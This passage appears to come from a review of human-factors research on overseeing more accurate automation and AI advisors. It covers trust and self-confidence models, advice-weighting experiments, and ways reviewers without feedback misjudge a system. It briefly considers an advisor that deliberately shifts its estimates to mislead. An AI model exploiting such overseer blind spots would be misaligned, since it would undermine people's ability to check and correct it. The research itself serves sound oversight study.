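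Operators showed more inertia when using manual control than when using automatic control. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992), Lee and Moray report that operators switched to manual when the automatic controls failed, but very few switched to automatic when the manual controls failed. The rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Effort cannot explain this difference, because turning on the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command.

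The operators could see that the plant was in trouble, and the automation could have done better than they did, but they still did not hand over control. Of the results from the plant experiments, this one bears most directly on outmatched overseers, but it may not generalize to every plant. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) modelled data from a later simulator of orange juice pasteurization, and gave its simulated operators an initial bias towards automatic control because the real operators seemed to have one.

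### A model of the delay

Gao and Lee wanted to explain how the delay arises. They adapted decision field theory, a psychological model in which a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. In their version, an operator has a belief about how capable the automation is and another about how capable they are themselves. Trust moves part of the way towards the first belief at each step, and self-confidence moves part of the way towards the second:

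trust now = (1 − *s*) × previous trust + *s* × believed capability of the automation + noise

self-confidence now = (1 − *s*) × previous self-confidence + *s* × believed capability of the operator + noise

The operator's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their self-confidence. They switch to automatic control when this difference rises above a threshold θ, and to manual control when it falls below −θ. In between, they keep the current mode.

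Suppose that an operator's own capability is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a fault cuts the automation's capability from 1 to 0.2 for three steps. She can see both capabilities at all times. With *s* at 0.5 and θ at 0.27, the values that Gao and Lee used, and no noise, the model gives this sequence:

| Step | Automation's capability | Preference for automation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
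| Before the fault | 1.0 | 0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.05 | Manual |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.23 | Manual |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.31 | Automatic |

She switches two steps too late in both directions, first leaving the automation on after it has become worse than she is, and then still controlling the plant by hand after it has become better.

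She would take much longer to return to automatic control if she could judge the automation only while using it, because after switching to manual control she would not see that someone had repaired the fault. Gao and Lee assume that in this situation her belief drifts slowly back to her initial belief. If she initially put the automation's capability at 1, and her belief recovers by a fiftieth of the remaining gap at each step (one of the rates they tested), she returns after about 90 steps instead of three. If she initially put it at 0.8, she never returns, because 0.8 exceeds her own 0.6 by less than the threshold.

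Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust recovered quickly after faults in some experiments and slowly in others. In their simulations, operators returned to repaired automation sooner if they could observe it while it was switched off.

The model also reproduces the all-or-nothing behaviour of real operators, who usually used automatic control for either all of a four-minute trial or none of it. According to the curve Gao and Lee fitted to their simulations, an operator whose trust and self-confidence are equal uses automation about 61% of the time. This rises to 95% when trust is higher by 0.5 and falls to 11% when self-confidence is higher by 0.5.

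They compared the model with data from 24 people and found that it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in automation use, depending on the condition. But they chose several of its settings to fit the same data, so the result does not show how well the model would predict the behaviour of new operators. They acknowledge that the model needs testing on other tasks.

### Tests on other tasks

De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) had people plan routes with an optional automated aid. According to Patton, participants used the aid more when it was more reliable, and more when their trust in it was high compared with their self-confidence. But those who planned routes badly by themselves were no more likely to use it than those who planned them well, which makes sense if their choices depended on how skilled they felt.

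People may make a similar comparison between trust and self-confidence when they share work with each other. *The dynamics of trust* reports a process-control experiment in which trust was related to handing over tasks in the same way for human partners as for automation, though the relationship was weaker for human partners.

Patton ran three experiments to test the rule with larger samples and see whether people use automation more on harder tasks. In the first, about 150 students dispatched trucks as soon as they were full while also matching package codes. They could turn on an alert that signaled when a truck was ready and was correct for 13 of 15 trucks. Students who never turned it on had the lowest trust and the highest self-confidence. Self-confidence also differed between students who used the alert once and those who used it at both opportunities, but trust did not.

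On average, the students rated their self-confidence at 6.4 out of 10 and their trust at 5.4, although they dispatched only about 60% of the trucks on time. They gave these ratings after deciding whether to use the alert, so some may have adjusted them to justify the decision.

When the package codes were harder to match, students' accuracy on that task fell from 93% to 81%, and they also dispatched fewer trucks on time. Yet their self-confidence and their use of the alert barely changed. The rule predicts this for people who don't notice they are doing worse.

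In Patton's second experiment, 50 people tried to work out which ship on a screen was following or hunting theirs. They were right 26% of the time alone and 43% of the time with an automated aid. This time the task itself varied in difficulty, with five to 20 other ships on the screen. Participants turned the aid on in 52% of trials with five ships and 63% of trials with 20. Patton takes this to suggest that difficulty matters when people can easily notice it, but the evidence is weak because a comparison of all four difficulty levels found no significant difference.

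This experiment also offered little support for the idea that the gap between trust and self-confidence predicts use of the aid. The gap correlated with use at 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 for trust alone, and neither correlation was statistically significant. People's performance without the aid was almost unrelated to how often they used it. Some kept turning it down even though they were right less than 20% of the time on their own.

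In the third experiment, Patton changed how difficult the task seemed while keeping its actual difficulty the same. Perceived workload and changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence both affected use of the aid. Together, the three experiments suggest that people respond to how well they think they are doing, which may differ considerably from their actual performance.

### Overseers who cannot see the results

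Self-confidence helps explain why measures of trust predict use so poorly. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and automation use in published studies and got about 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in use. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and many came from small samples. The average is evidence against predicting use from trust alone, but not against the switching rule, which depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence.

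The plant experiments also gave people unusually good information. Operators could see how much milk they were producing, try both kinds of control and compare the results. Patton's participants in the ship experiment learned after each trial whether their answer was right, but not whether they or the aid had caused a mistake. She suggests that they may not have realized how much the aid was helping. If people misjudge when to hand over control even with as much information as the plant operators had, an overseer who never sees the correct answer is likely to find this decision harder.

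Gao and Lee's model gives a more specific prediction for the reviewer who is right 75% of the time and supervises a system that is right 95% of the time. Without feedback, she might estimate the system's capability from how often it agrees with her, which is 72.5% of the time. If she knows her own accuracy and has to choose a general policy of accepting or overriding, her preference for the system settles at 0.725 − 0.75, or −0.025. This is far too small to cross a threshold of 0.27 in either direction, so if random variation is small, she keeps whichever policy she started with.

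Improving the system would not change this, because even a flawless one would agree with her only 75% of the time, so her trust would never exceed her self-confidence. If she began by overriding the system, she would keep doing so however accurate it became. She would also keep accepting its answers if she had started that way, even if its accuracy fell to 50%, because it would still agree with her half the time and her preference would be −0.25. The threshold comes from a single simulated plant, and a real reviewer can vary her decision from one statement to the next. But the model predicts that without feedback, overseers' reliance will depend mostly on their initial beliefs and habits, and very little on whether they or the system are more accurate.

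## Judge-advisor experiments: how much weight people give to better advice

The plant operators chose who should run a pump for the next few minutes. An overseer who reviews a system's answers one at a time makes the narrower choice of how far to let each one change her own answer. Psychologists study this choice with judge-advisor experiments, most of which use human advisors.

### How the experiments work

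The participant, called the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer to the same question, and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, the weight of advice measures how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge estimates that a bridge is 800 metres long and her advisor says 1,000. If her final estimate is 860 metres, the weight of advice is 60/200, or 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it fully would give 1. Moving away from the advice, to 780 metres, would give −0.1. Researchers usually record such cases as 0, which makes people seem slightly more receptive than they are.

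*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies, about four-fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, the advisor is an anonymous stranger, the decision takes minutes, and the judge has at most a small bonus at stake. An overseer at work may see the same system every day and have to answer for its mistakes. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people combine two opinions than of what they do when their job depends on the result.

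### How far people move

A meta-analysis combined 346 measurements of the weight of advice from 129 samples totalling 17,296 people. On average, judges moved 39% of the way towards the advice. Two equally accurate people with independent errors would do best to average their estimates, so judges seem to favour their own. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, or giving one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants.

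Judges moved 32% of the way toward the advisor's estimate when experimenters described the advisor as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. They barely distinguished poor advisors from unknown ones. Even 48% is too little if the advisor is more accurate than the judge, because the advisor's estimate then deserves more than half the weight. The true figures may be lower, because the pattern of results suggests that some studies that found low weights were never published. Adjusting for this reduces the figure for high-quality advisors to 41%.

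The theory section considered a person whose errors have a variance of 4 and an advisor whose errors have a variance of 1. With the weights from the meta-analysis, the person's final estimates would have these variances:

| Weight of advice | Error variance of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (person alone) | 4.00 |
| 0.32 (low-quality description) | 1.95 |
| 0.37 (neutral description) | 1.72 |
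| 0.48 (high-quality description) | 1.31 |
| 0.80 (best possible) | 0.80 |
| 1 (advisor alone) | 1.00 |

A judge who moves 48% of the way toward the advice gets 84% of the improvement it could give her, but she is still less accurate than the advisor. Someone who consults a colleague will naturally compare the result with what she would have done alone, and this judge has improved on that. Someone who supervises a more accurate system should also compare the result with what the system would have done without her. If she weighs its advice as this judge did, she makes the result less accurate.

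The second comparison gets less favourable as the advisor improves. A judge who always moves 48% of the way towards the advisor's estimate outperforms the advisor only if her own error variance is less than about 2.8 times the advisor's. If her error variance is 9 and the advisor's is 1, her final estimates have an error variance of 2.66.

Judges who give advice the same average weight can also differ in strategy, which affects their accuracy. Bednarik and Schultze point out that earlier research compared averaging with choosing one of the two estimates, and neglected the unequally weighted compromises that judges often make. Suppose a judge adopts the advice outright 48% of the time and ignores it otherwise, with no sense of which estimate is better in each case. Her average weight is still 0.48, but because she never combines the estimates, their errors can't cancel out. Her error variance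 is 2.56, compared with 1.31 if she gave the advice a weight of 0.48 every time.

### What raises or lowers the weight

Judges who are more confident in their own answers take less advice. This would be sensible if confidence tracked accuracy closely, but the link is often weak. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), argues that having power over others makes people more confident and so less open to advice.

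See and colleagues ran four studies on power and advice-taking. In the first, 208 people about to start a business degree rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. The second measured power and advice-taking in an estimation task, and the last two manipulated how powerful participants felt. People with more power took less advice in all four studies, and their higher confidence helped explain why. In the fourth, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers. The advice in these studies came from people, but putting someone in charge of an AI system might also make her discount its output more without making her any better at the task.

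*Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), a working paper by Francesca Gino and Don Moore, reported that people gave advice too little weight on easy tasks and too much on hard ones. If the same is true of people overseeing a more capable AI, they might defer to it more on the tasks where they are weakest.

But this finding is now in doubt. Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* belongs to a project where Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from. In a 2024 note there, Moore says he believes Gino collected and analysed the data, and that he never had the raw data. He adds that a replication failed to confirm the results and that he is unsure what to think of the paper's claims. Three other online experiments, with 1,500 people in total, found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice relative to other people's as a task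 became harder. These results support a shift towards algorithms on hard tasks, but not the claim that people overweight advice in general.

The weight people give advice also depends on whether they think it comes from a person or a machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people estimate a stranger's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice. Those who believed it came from an algorithm weighted it at about 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who believed it came from other people. In another experiment, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

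*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found the opposite preference. Participants could tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. An overseer who learns the right answers will see even a system that is 95% accurate fail once in every 20 cases on average.

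### When people know the advisor is better

Most of these experiments leave open whether judges discount good advice because they don't realize how good it is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 89 people and seven openly artificial advisors.

On each trial, participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought the dots were moving, and stated how likely their answer was to be close enough to count as correct. They then saw an advisor's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. They completed 54 trials with each advisor and earned more money for more accurate answers.

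The researchers built seven advisors around each participant's own record. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. The other five matched the participant's accuracy. Of these, one expressed 20 points more confidence than the participant, and one expressed 20 points less. A third had confidence that closely tracked whether it was right, while a fourth had uninformative confidence. The last also copied the participant's average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity.

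Zonca and colleagues compared participants' final answers with a Bayesian benchmark, a statistical model that calculated the best final answer available on each trial. The model used only information that the participant also had: the two answers, the two levels of confidence, and what the trials so far had revealed about each party's accuracy, confidence and metacognitive sensitivity.

In the first experiment, with 46 people, participants had to learn about the advisors from the results. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 51% on average after advice. But they moved only 36% of the way towards the advice, although the advisors were on average as accurate as they were. The shortfall from the benchmark depended heavily on the advisor:

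| Advisor, compared with the participant | Shortfall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More accurate | 12 |
| Confidence more informative | 8 |
| Same in all respects | 4 |
| Less confident | 4 |
| More confident | 3 (not significant) |
| Less accurate | 1 (not significant) |
| Confidence uninformative | 0 (not significant) |

Participants thus lost the most potential accuracy with the best advisors. Advice from the more accurate advisor raised their accuracy by 16 points, the largest gain of all, but they remained 6 points less accurate than the advisor. The benchmark was about 6 points above the advisor, so participants' own opinions could have improved on the advice if combined well with it. The benchmark is a demanding standard because no one can do such calculations in their head, but participants would have done better even by copying this advisor every time.

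Zonca and colleagues attribute the losses to two errors. The first is egocentric discounting, which applied to confidence as well as to answers. Participants underused both their own confidence and the advisor's, but the shortfall was more than seven times as large for the advisor's. They moved further toward the advisor's answer when the advisor was very sure, but not nearly as far as they should have.

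The second error is a failure to apply general knowledge about an advisor to individual cases. Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisors, but not nearly enough. The estimates imply that a 20-percentage-point advantage in accuracy raised the weight of advice by about 0.06, when it should have raised it by about 0.17. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), a summary of the research, compares this to telling oneself that an expert knows more on average, "but not in this particular case". Participants also gave too much weight to advisors who were more confident in general, whether or not those advisors were more accurate.

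This might still have been partly because participants didn't know how much more accurate the advisor was. After the first experiment's trials with the more accurate advisor, they rated it about 10 points more accurate than themselves, when the real gap was 20. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told 43 new participants, before each set of trials, how accurate and how confident they and the advisor were. The researchers also showed participants a graph of how well their own confidence and the advisor's separated right answers from wrong ones.

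The results hardly changed. Participants moved 35% of the way towards the advice on average, and the shortfall with the more accurate advisor was 10 points instead of 12. They finished 4 points below that advisor, even though they had been shown on a screen that it was better. Knowing their own record reduced their overconfidence, but their confidence still averaged 63%, compared with an accuracy of 47%.

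Participants varied widely in how much they gained from advice. The third who used advice worst gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisors, while the third who used it best gained 13 points on average. Participants who were overconfident, or whose confidence poorly distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, used advice less well and tended to be less accurate to begin with. Zonca and colleagues call this a "triple burden" because the people who most need advice also tend to be worse at noticing that they need it and worse at using it. These are correlations, but they give reason to doubt that the weakest overseers will compensate by deferring more.

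### Learning about an advisor without feedback

Zonca and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every trial. An overseer who never sees it has to judge the system some other way, and Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. If a judge is 80% sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, she gives the advisor a 20% chance of being right. If she is only 55% sure, she holds the disagreement against the advisor much less. An advisor therefore earns trust mainly by agreeing with answers the judge feels sure about.

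This can work better than counting all agreements equally, which made the reviewer's system seem slightly worse than she is. Suppose she judges 100 statements, feels sure of 50 of her answers and gets 48 of those right. If the system is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent of hers, it agrees with about 91% of those 50 answers. That is well above her overall accuracy of 75%, so she has evidence that the system is better than she is.

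The method fails if she is confidently wrong more often. Suppose that only 40 of the 50 answers she feels sure of are right, while 35 of the other 50 are. She has made ten confident mistakes and 15 hesitant ones. Consider three systems that are right about everything she is right about, but differ in which of her mistakes they repeat:

| System | Its accuracy | Agreement with all her answers | Agreement with her confident answers |
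|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats none of her mistakes | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| Repeats five hesitant mistakes | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Repeats all ten confident mistakes | 90% | 85% | 100% |

The least accurate system seems best by either measure, and the flawless one never seems better than the other two. When a system corrects a confident mistake, the reviewer cannot tell the correction from a system error. If she is 95% sure of her answer, she gives the system only a 5% chance of being right, and she trusts it less next time. Yet she needs these corrections most, because she is unlikely to recheck answers she feels sure about.

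In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people make this mistake. Forty-six volunteers did the same dot-counting task, and half of them received feedback. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the volunteer only 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time.

The researchers produced this contrast by varying only how often each advisor agreed with the volunteers' wrong answers. In every ten encounters, they expected a volunteer to be right seven times and wrong three times. Both advisors agreed with an average of 5.5 of the seven right answers. Of the three wrong answers, the accurate advisor agreed with an average of 0.5 and the agreeable advisor with 2.5. The agreeable advisor was therefore slightly more likely to agree when the volunteer was wrong than when the volunteer was right, so its agreement should have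 made volunteers less sure of their answers.

Without feedback, the volunteers' trust ratings followed how often advisors agreed with them and showed no effect of accuracy. Accurate advisors did have more influence on the volunteers' final answers, though agreement had the larger effect. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that volunteers had picked up some information about accuracy from their own confidence. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect on trust, but volunteers still gave extra trust to advisors who often agreed with them.

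In a third experiment, the advisors were equally accurate and agreed with the volunteer equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. When the volunteer's answer was right, one advisor agreed 80% of the time if the volunteer felt sure and 60% of the time if the volunteer felt unsure. Another did the reverse, and a third agreed 70% of the time in both cases.

Volunteers without feedback trusted the first advisor most, as the theory predicts, although the difference was statistically clear only between the first and third advisors. Volunteers with feedback trusted the second advisor more than the first, which makes sense because support is more useful to people when they are unsure than when they already feel certain. Without feedback, people seem to prefer an advisor that tells them what they are already sure of.

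### Why people discount advice

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two of several possible explanations for these results. One is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and adjust it too little. The other is that people know the reasons for their own answer but usually not those for the advisor's, so their own seems better supported.

*Seeking advice* cites two findings in favour of the second explanation. People take more advice when they say they know little about a topic and when a task is difficult. The evidence on difficulty comes from Gino and Moore's paper, so that part of the case is now weak. The second explanation also can't easily account for all the discounting in Zonca and colleagues' experiments, where participants saw moving dots for half a second and had few reasons of their own to recall. Anchoring fits better, because participants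 gave more weight to advisors as they improved, but not enough.

Discounting advice may also be a sensible precaution. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a research chapter on advice-taking, argues that laboratory experiments give too narrow a view. Participants would earn more by taking more advice, but outside the laboratory, trusting too readily can do serious harm. Evolution and culture may therefore have led people to assume by default that their own information is more reliable, and they don't revise that assumption during a short experiment.

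The arithmetic supports this defence when advice is bad. A judge who always averages her estimate with her advisor's does worse than she would alone once the advisor's error variance is more than three times hers. If she moves only 32% of the way toward the advice, the advisor's variance has to be more than five times hers before the advice does harm. Discounting also limits the damage from a hostile advisor. If an advisor deliberately shifts its estimate away from the truth, this adds about six times as much squared error for a judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.8 as for one who gives it 0.32.

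The chapter reports an experiment testing whether people discount advice more when they have reason to be suspicious. Participants estimated the dates of historical events with help from two advisors. The experimenters said that one would always give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead, but both generated advice in exactly the same way. Participants also rated whether each piece of advice seemed honest.

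Even when participants rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trustworthy advisor and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. The reported averages imply that their final answers were off by about 8.4 years with the trustworthy advisor, whose honesty they had been assured of, and 13.9 years with the suspect one, while the advice was off by about 8 years in both cases. The experiment had only 17 participants, but an earlier one with the same design gave the same results, so suspicion clearly makes people give advice less weight.

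Zonca and colleagues' experiments suggest that suspicion does not fully explain why people discount advice. Their advisors were openly artificial, behaved consistently and had no stated motive to deceive, and participants could check every answer. Participants still moved only about 36% of the way toward the advice. This could be a habit carried over from everyday life, but if so, it persisted where it did not protect them from anything.

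Discounting advice does little harm when the advisor is poor. In the first experiment, participants finished within about one point of the benchmark when their advisor was 20 points less accurate than they were, but fell 12 points short when the advisor was 20 points more accurate. Discounting therefore suits a supervisor who usually knows more than those she supervises, which an outmatched overseer does not.

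## Experiments with AI advice: how self-confidence predicts acceptance

In judge-advisor experiments, where most of the advice came from other people, participants who were more confident in their own answers took less of it. Experiments with AI advisors test whether the same is true of advice from AI, and whether self-confidence predicts acceptance better than trust in the AI does.

### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI

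In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), Chong, Zhang and colleagues had 100 people solve chess puzzles with help from an AI system. Their later article *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023) describes the procedure. In each of 30 puzzles, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final move. They then learned whether the final move was advantageous and rated, on five-point scales, how good they and the AI were at making chess moves.

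For half of the participants, the AI suggested the best move in 80% of the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the last ten. For the other half, it did so in 20% of the first 20 and 80% of the last ten. In the remaining puzzles, it suggested the seventh-best move, which was always a losing choice. Participants gained five points for a good final move and lost five for a bad one, and anyone who finished above 40 won a prize. Accepting every suggestion would have earned about 30 points in the first group and −30 in the second, so participants had to reject some suggestions to win.

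Chong and colleagues found that participants' self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, guided whether they accepted its suggestions. Participants often blamed themselves for the AI's failures, so a poor AI lowered their self-confidence, which led them to rely on it more. The feedback made this misplaced blame easy because it covered only the final move. A player who gave up a good move for a bad suggestion saw the bad result without learning that the original move had been good.

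Trust did matter in another of the group's experiments, where participants designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that support bridges and roofs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, which summarizes both projects, reports that confidence in the AI and self-confidence affected acceptance in opposite directions. This result is closer to the switching rule from the plant simulators, in which the gap between trust and self-confidence determines what people do.

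Other experiments also suggest that beliefs about the AI matter. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2021) recruited more than 1,100 online workers and found that their beliefs about how well people and AI perform a task affected whether they followed the AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reported the 0.425 correlation between trust scores and following advice, also found that people with higher scores used the AI's explanations slightly more often, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) accordingly says only that the chess result suggests self-confidence may contribute more to reliance than confidence in the AI does.

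The link between self-confidence and acceptance in the chess study is also correlational. The researchers controlled how good the AI was, but not how confident people felt. Players who rated themselves lower may have differed in other ways, such as being weaker at chess, which would have given them better reason to accept the AI's advice.

### How far acceptance falls as confidence rises

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured confidence in each answer rather than in general skill. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the answer of an AI system that the researchers described as about 76% accurate.

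In the 206 cases where the participant and the AI disagreed, participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1, and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Some of this drop could be because people were more confident when they were right, so Cohen and colleagues adjusted for whether the participant's first answer and the AI's answer were correct. Each extra point of confidence still multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Starting from 81.8%, one extra point would reduce the chance of adoption to about 72%.

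Among equally accurate participants, the more confident ones were still less likely to accept the AI's advice. This analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but the drop in acceptance is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Participants were also more confident than their results justified. Their average confidence before seeing the AI's answer was 3.66 out of 5, although only 37.0% of their first answers were right. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, far below the 76% they had been told the AI achieved.

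In two further experiments, participants saw the AI's answer either alone or with additional information, such as a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the probability it gave each option. On the visual puzzles, none of these additions clearly improved on the answer alone. On questions from a law school admission test, written explanations from a language model raised participants' accuracy to 72.5%, from 48.5% with the answer alone. The AI by itself was 60% accurate. Even with the explanations, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

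In all such studies, only a confidence rating taken before the advice can show whether self-confidence leads people to reject it. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports a correlation of 0.36 between reliance and confidence in the final answer, which seems to contradict Cohen and colleagues, but the students rated their confidence after receiving AI help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence the AI expresses, an effect discussed in the next section.

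### Where people can judge their own answers

Sticking with an answer when confident is a good policy if people's confident answers are usually right, which depends on the task. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change*, participants judged which of two displays of moving dots was closer to vertical, then saw a human's or a machine's answer and could change their own. They could tell fairly well when they had answered correctly. Even so, their confidence was a better predictor than their accuracy of whether they changed their answers.

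People seem to be much worse at judging their own accuracy when they try to recognize AI-written text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants saw pairs of texts and picked the one that a human had written. Those who received no feedback made the most errors when they were most confident, and at the highest confidence level they did worse than chance. Participants who were told the right answers were just as confident on average, but their high confidence was justified.

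*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* also found that participants who correctly rejected bad advice were more confident in their final decisions than those who made mistakes, but participants who correctly abandoned a wrong answer to follow the advice were not. People who correct an error by deferring may therefore get little sense of having done the right thing.

### Counting useful and harmful reliance separately

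Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that measure how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, which an acceptance rate alone cannot show. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that people accept when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that they reject when their first answer was right. For yes-or-no judgements, these are the two shares in the theory section's formula for final accuracy.

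In that section's example, the system was right in 95 of its 110 disagreements with the reviewer. When she overrode it selectively, she accepted its verdict in 75 of those 95 cases and rejected it in 10 of the 15 where it was wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final verdicts right, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95/95 = 100% | 0/15 = 0% | 380 |
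| Overrides selectively | 75/95 = 79% | 10/15 = 67% | 370 |
| Overrides every disagreement | 0/95 = 0% | 15/15 = 100% | 300 |

If the two ratios were averaged, the selective reviewer would score highest, at 73% compared with 50% for the other two, even though she gets fewer verdicts right than the reviewer who accepts everything. When the system is much more accurate than the person, relative AI reliance covers far more cases than relative self-reliance. Here, each percentage point of relative AI reliance adds about six times as many correct verdicts.

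This matters for judging any change to a system, because one ratio often rises while the other falls. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. Such a change could help an overseer whom the AI outperforms but harm a skilled one. Researchers now often report results for right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

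### People who overrate their performance

He and colleagues used these ratios to study people who overrate themselves. They gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions in batches of six. Participants answered each question, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After the batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

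In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. Among the quarter of participants with the lowest scores, 73% did so, compared with 11% of those with the highest.

| Average in the first batch | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 58% | 27% |
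| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted AI, so trust does not explain the difference in reliance.

But the way they formed the groups exaggerates the role of self-confidence. Suppose two people both estimate that they got four questions right. One accepted all the AI's answers and got four right. The other rejected some good advice and got two. Only the second counts as overestimating, although both were equally confident. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, which makes them more likely to be classed as overestimating.

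The overestimators' low relative self-reliance also suggests that they were poor at telling which answer was better, in addition to being reluctant to switch. When the AI was wrong, they kept only 27% of their own correct answers, and they would have kept more if they had only been reluctant to switch. The 27% figure is imprecise because each participant received wrong advice on just two questions per batch.

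A short tutorial that showed participants their mistakes made their self-estimates more accurate. Overestimators' relative AI reliance then rose from 24% to 36%, which was not significant by the strict standard He and colleagues used. Underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the underestimators came to overrate themselves, or lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes. Luck probably contributed too, because people who score unusually high or low on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six, with or without a tutorial.

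### Two months with a more accurate AI

Most of these experiments lasted no more than two hours, which gave people little time to learn that an AI was better than they were. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies of three sessions each, with an AI system that rated companies' credit more accurately than its users did. An earlier paper by the same team, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, gives details of two experiments with this design.

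In those two experiments, 257 business students rated 30 companies on a 20-point scale over about two months. After each rating, they saw the AI's rating and could revise their own only if they said they accepted the advice. They accepted it in 2,520 of 7,710 decisions (33%). They saw a summary of their performance after each session but did not learn during the session how accurate individual ratings were.

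The students were more likely to accept advice that was further from their own rating, by about seven percentage points for each point of difference. But when they accepted distant advice, they moved a smaller share of the way towards it. In the theory section's model of numerical estimates, the best weight on the AI's estimate does not depend on how far it is from the person's own. A large gap usually means that the weaker judge has made a large error, so when these students accepted distant advice, they made proportionally smaller corrections to what were usually their larger errors.

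Across the six studies, users' first estimates grew more similar to the AI's as they gained experience. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' own summary for the Journal of Management Studies, reports that users also became more accurate and more reliant on the AI, but most still settled between its rating and their own. Those who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors, a correlation to be expected when the AI is more accurate. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

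In the two experiments with students, Lee and colleagues found that people favoured their first estimates for weeks while working with a system that outperformed them. The experiments did not measure self-confidence, so they don't show that it was the reason. Anchoring, which is one explanation for why people discount human advice, could equally be the reason.

### When one AI confirms a wrong answer

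People can do very well with advice from an AI that outperforms them. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organized quiz contests for 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed.

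The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for one of the two AIs picked at random. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more often than if they had always picked the better of the two AI answers (77.6%). This result was more likely in this setting because the question writers set out to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI.

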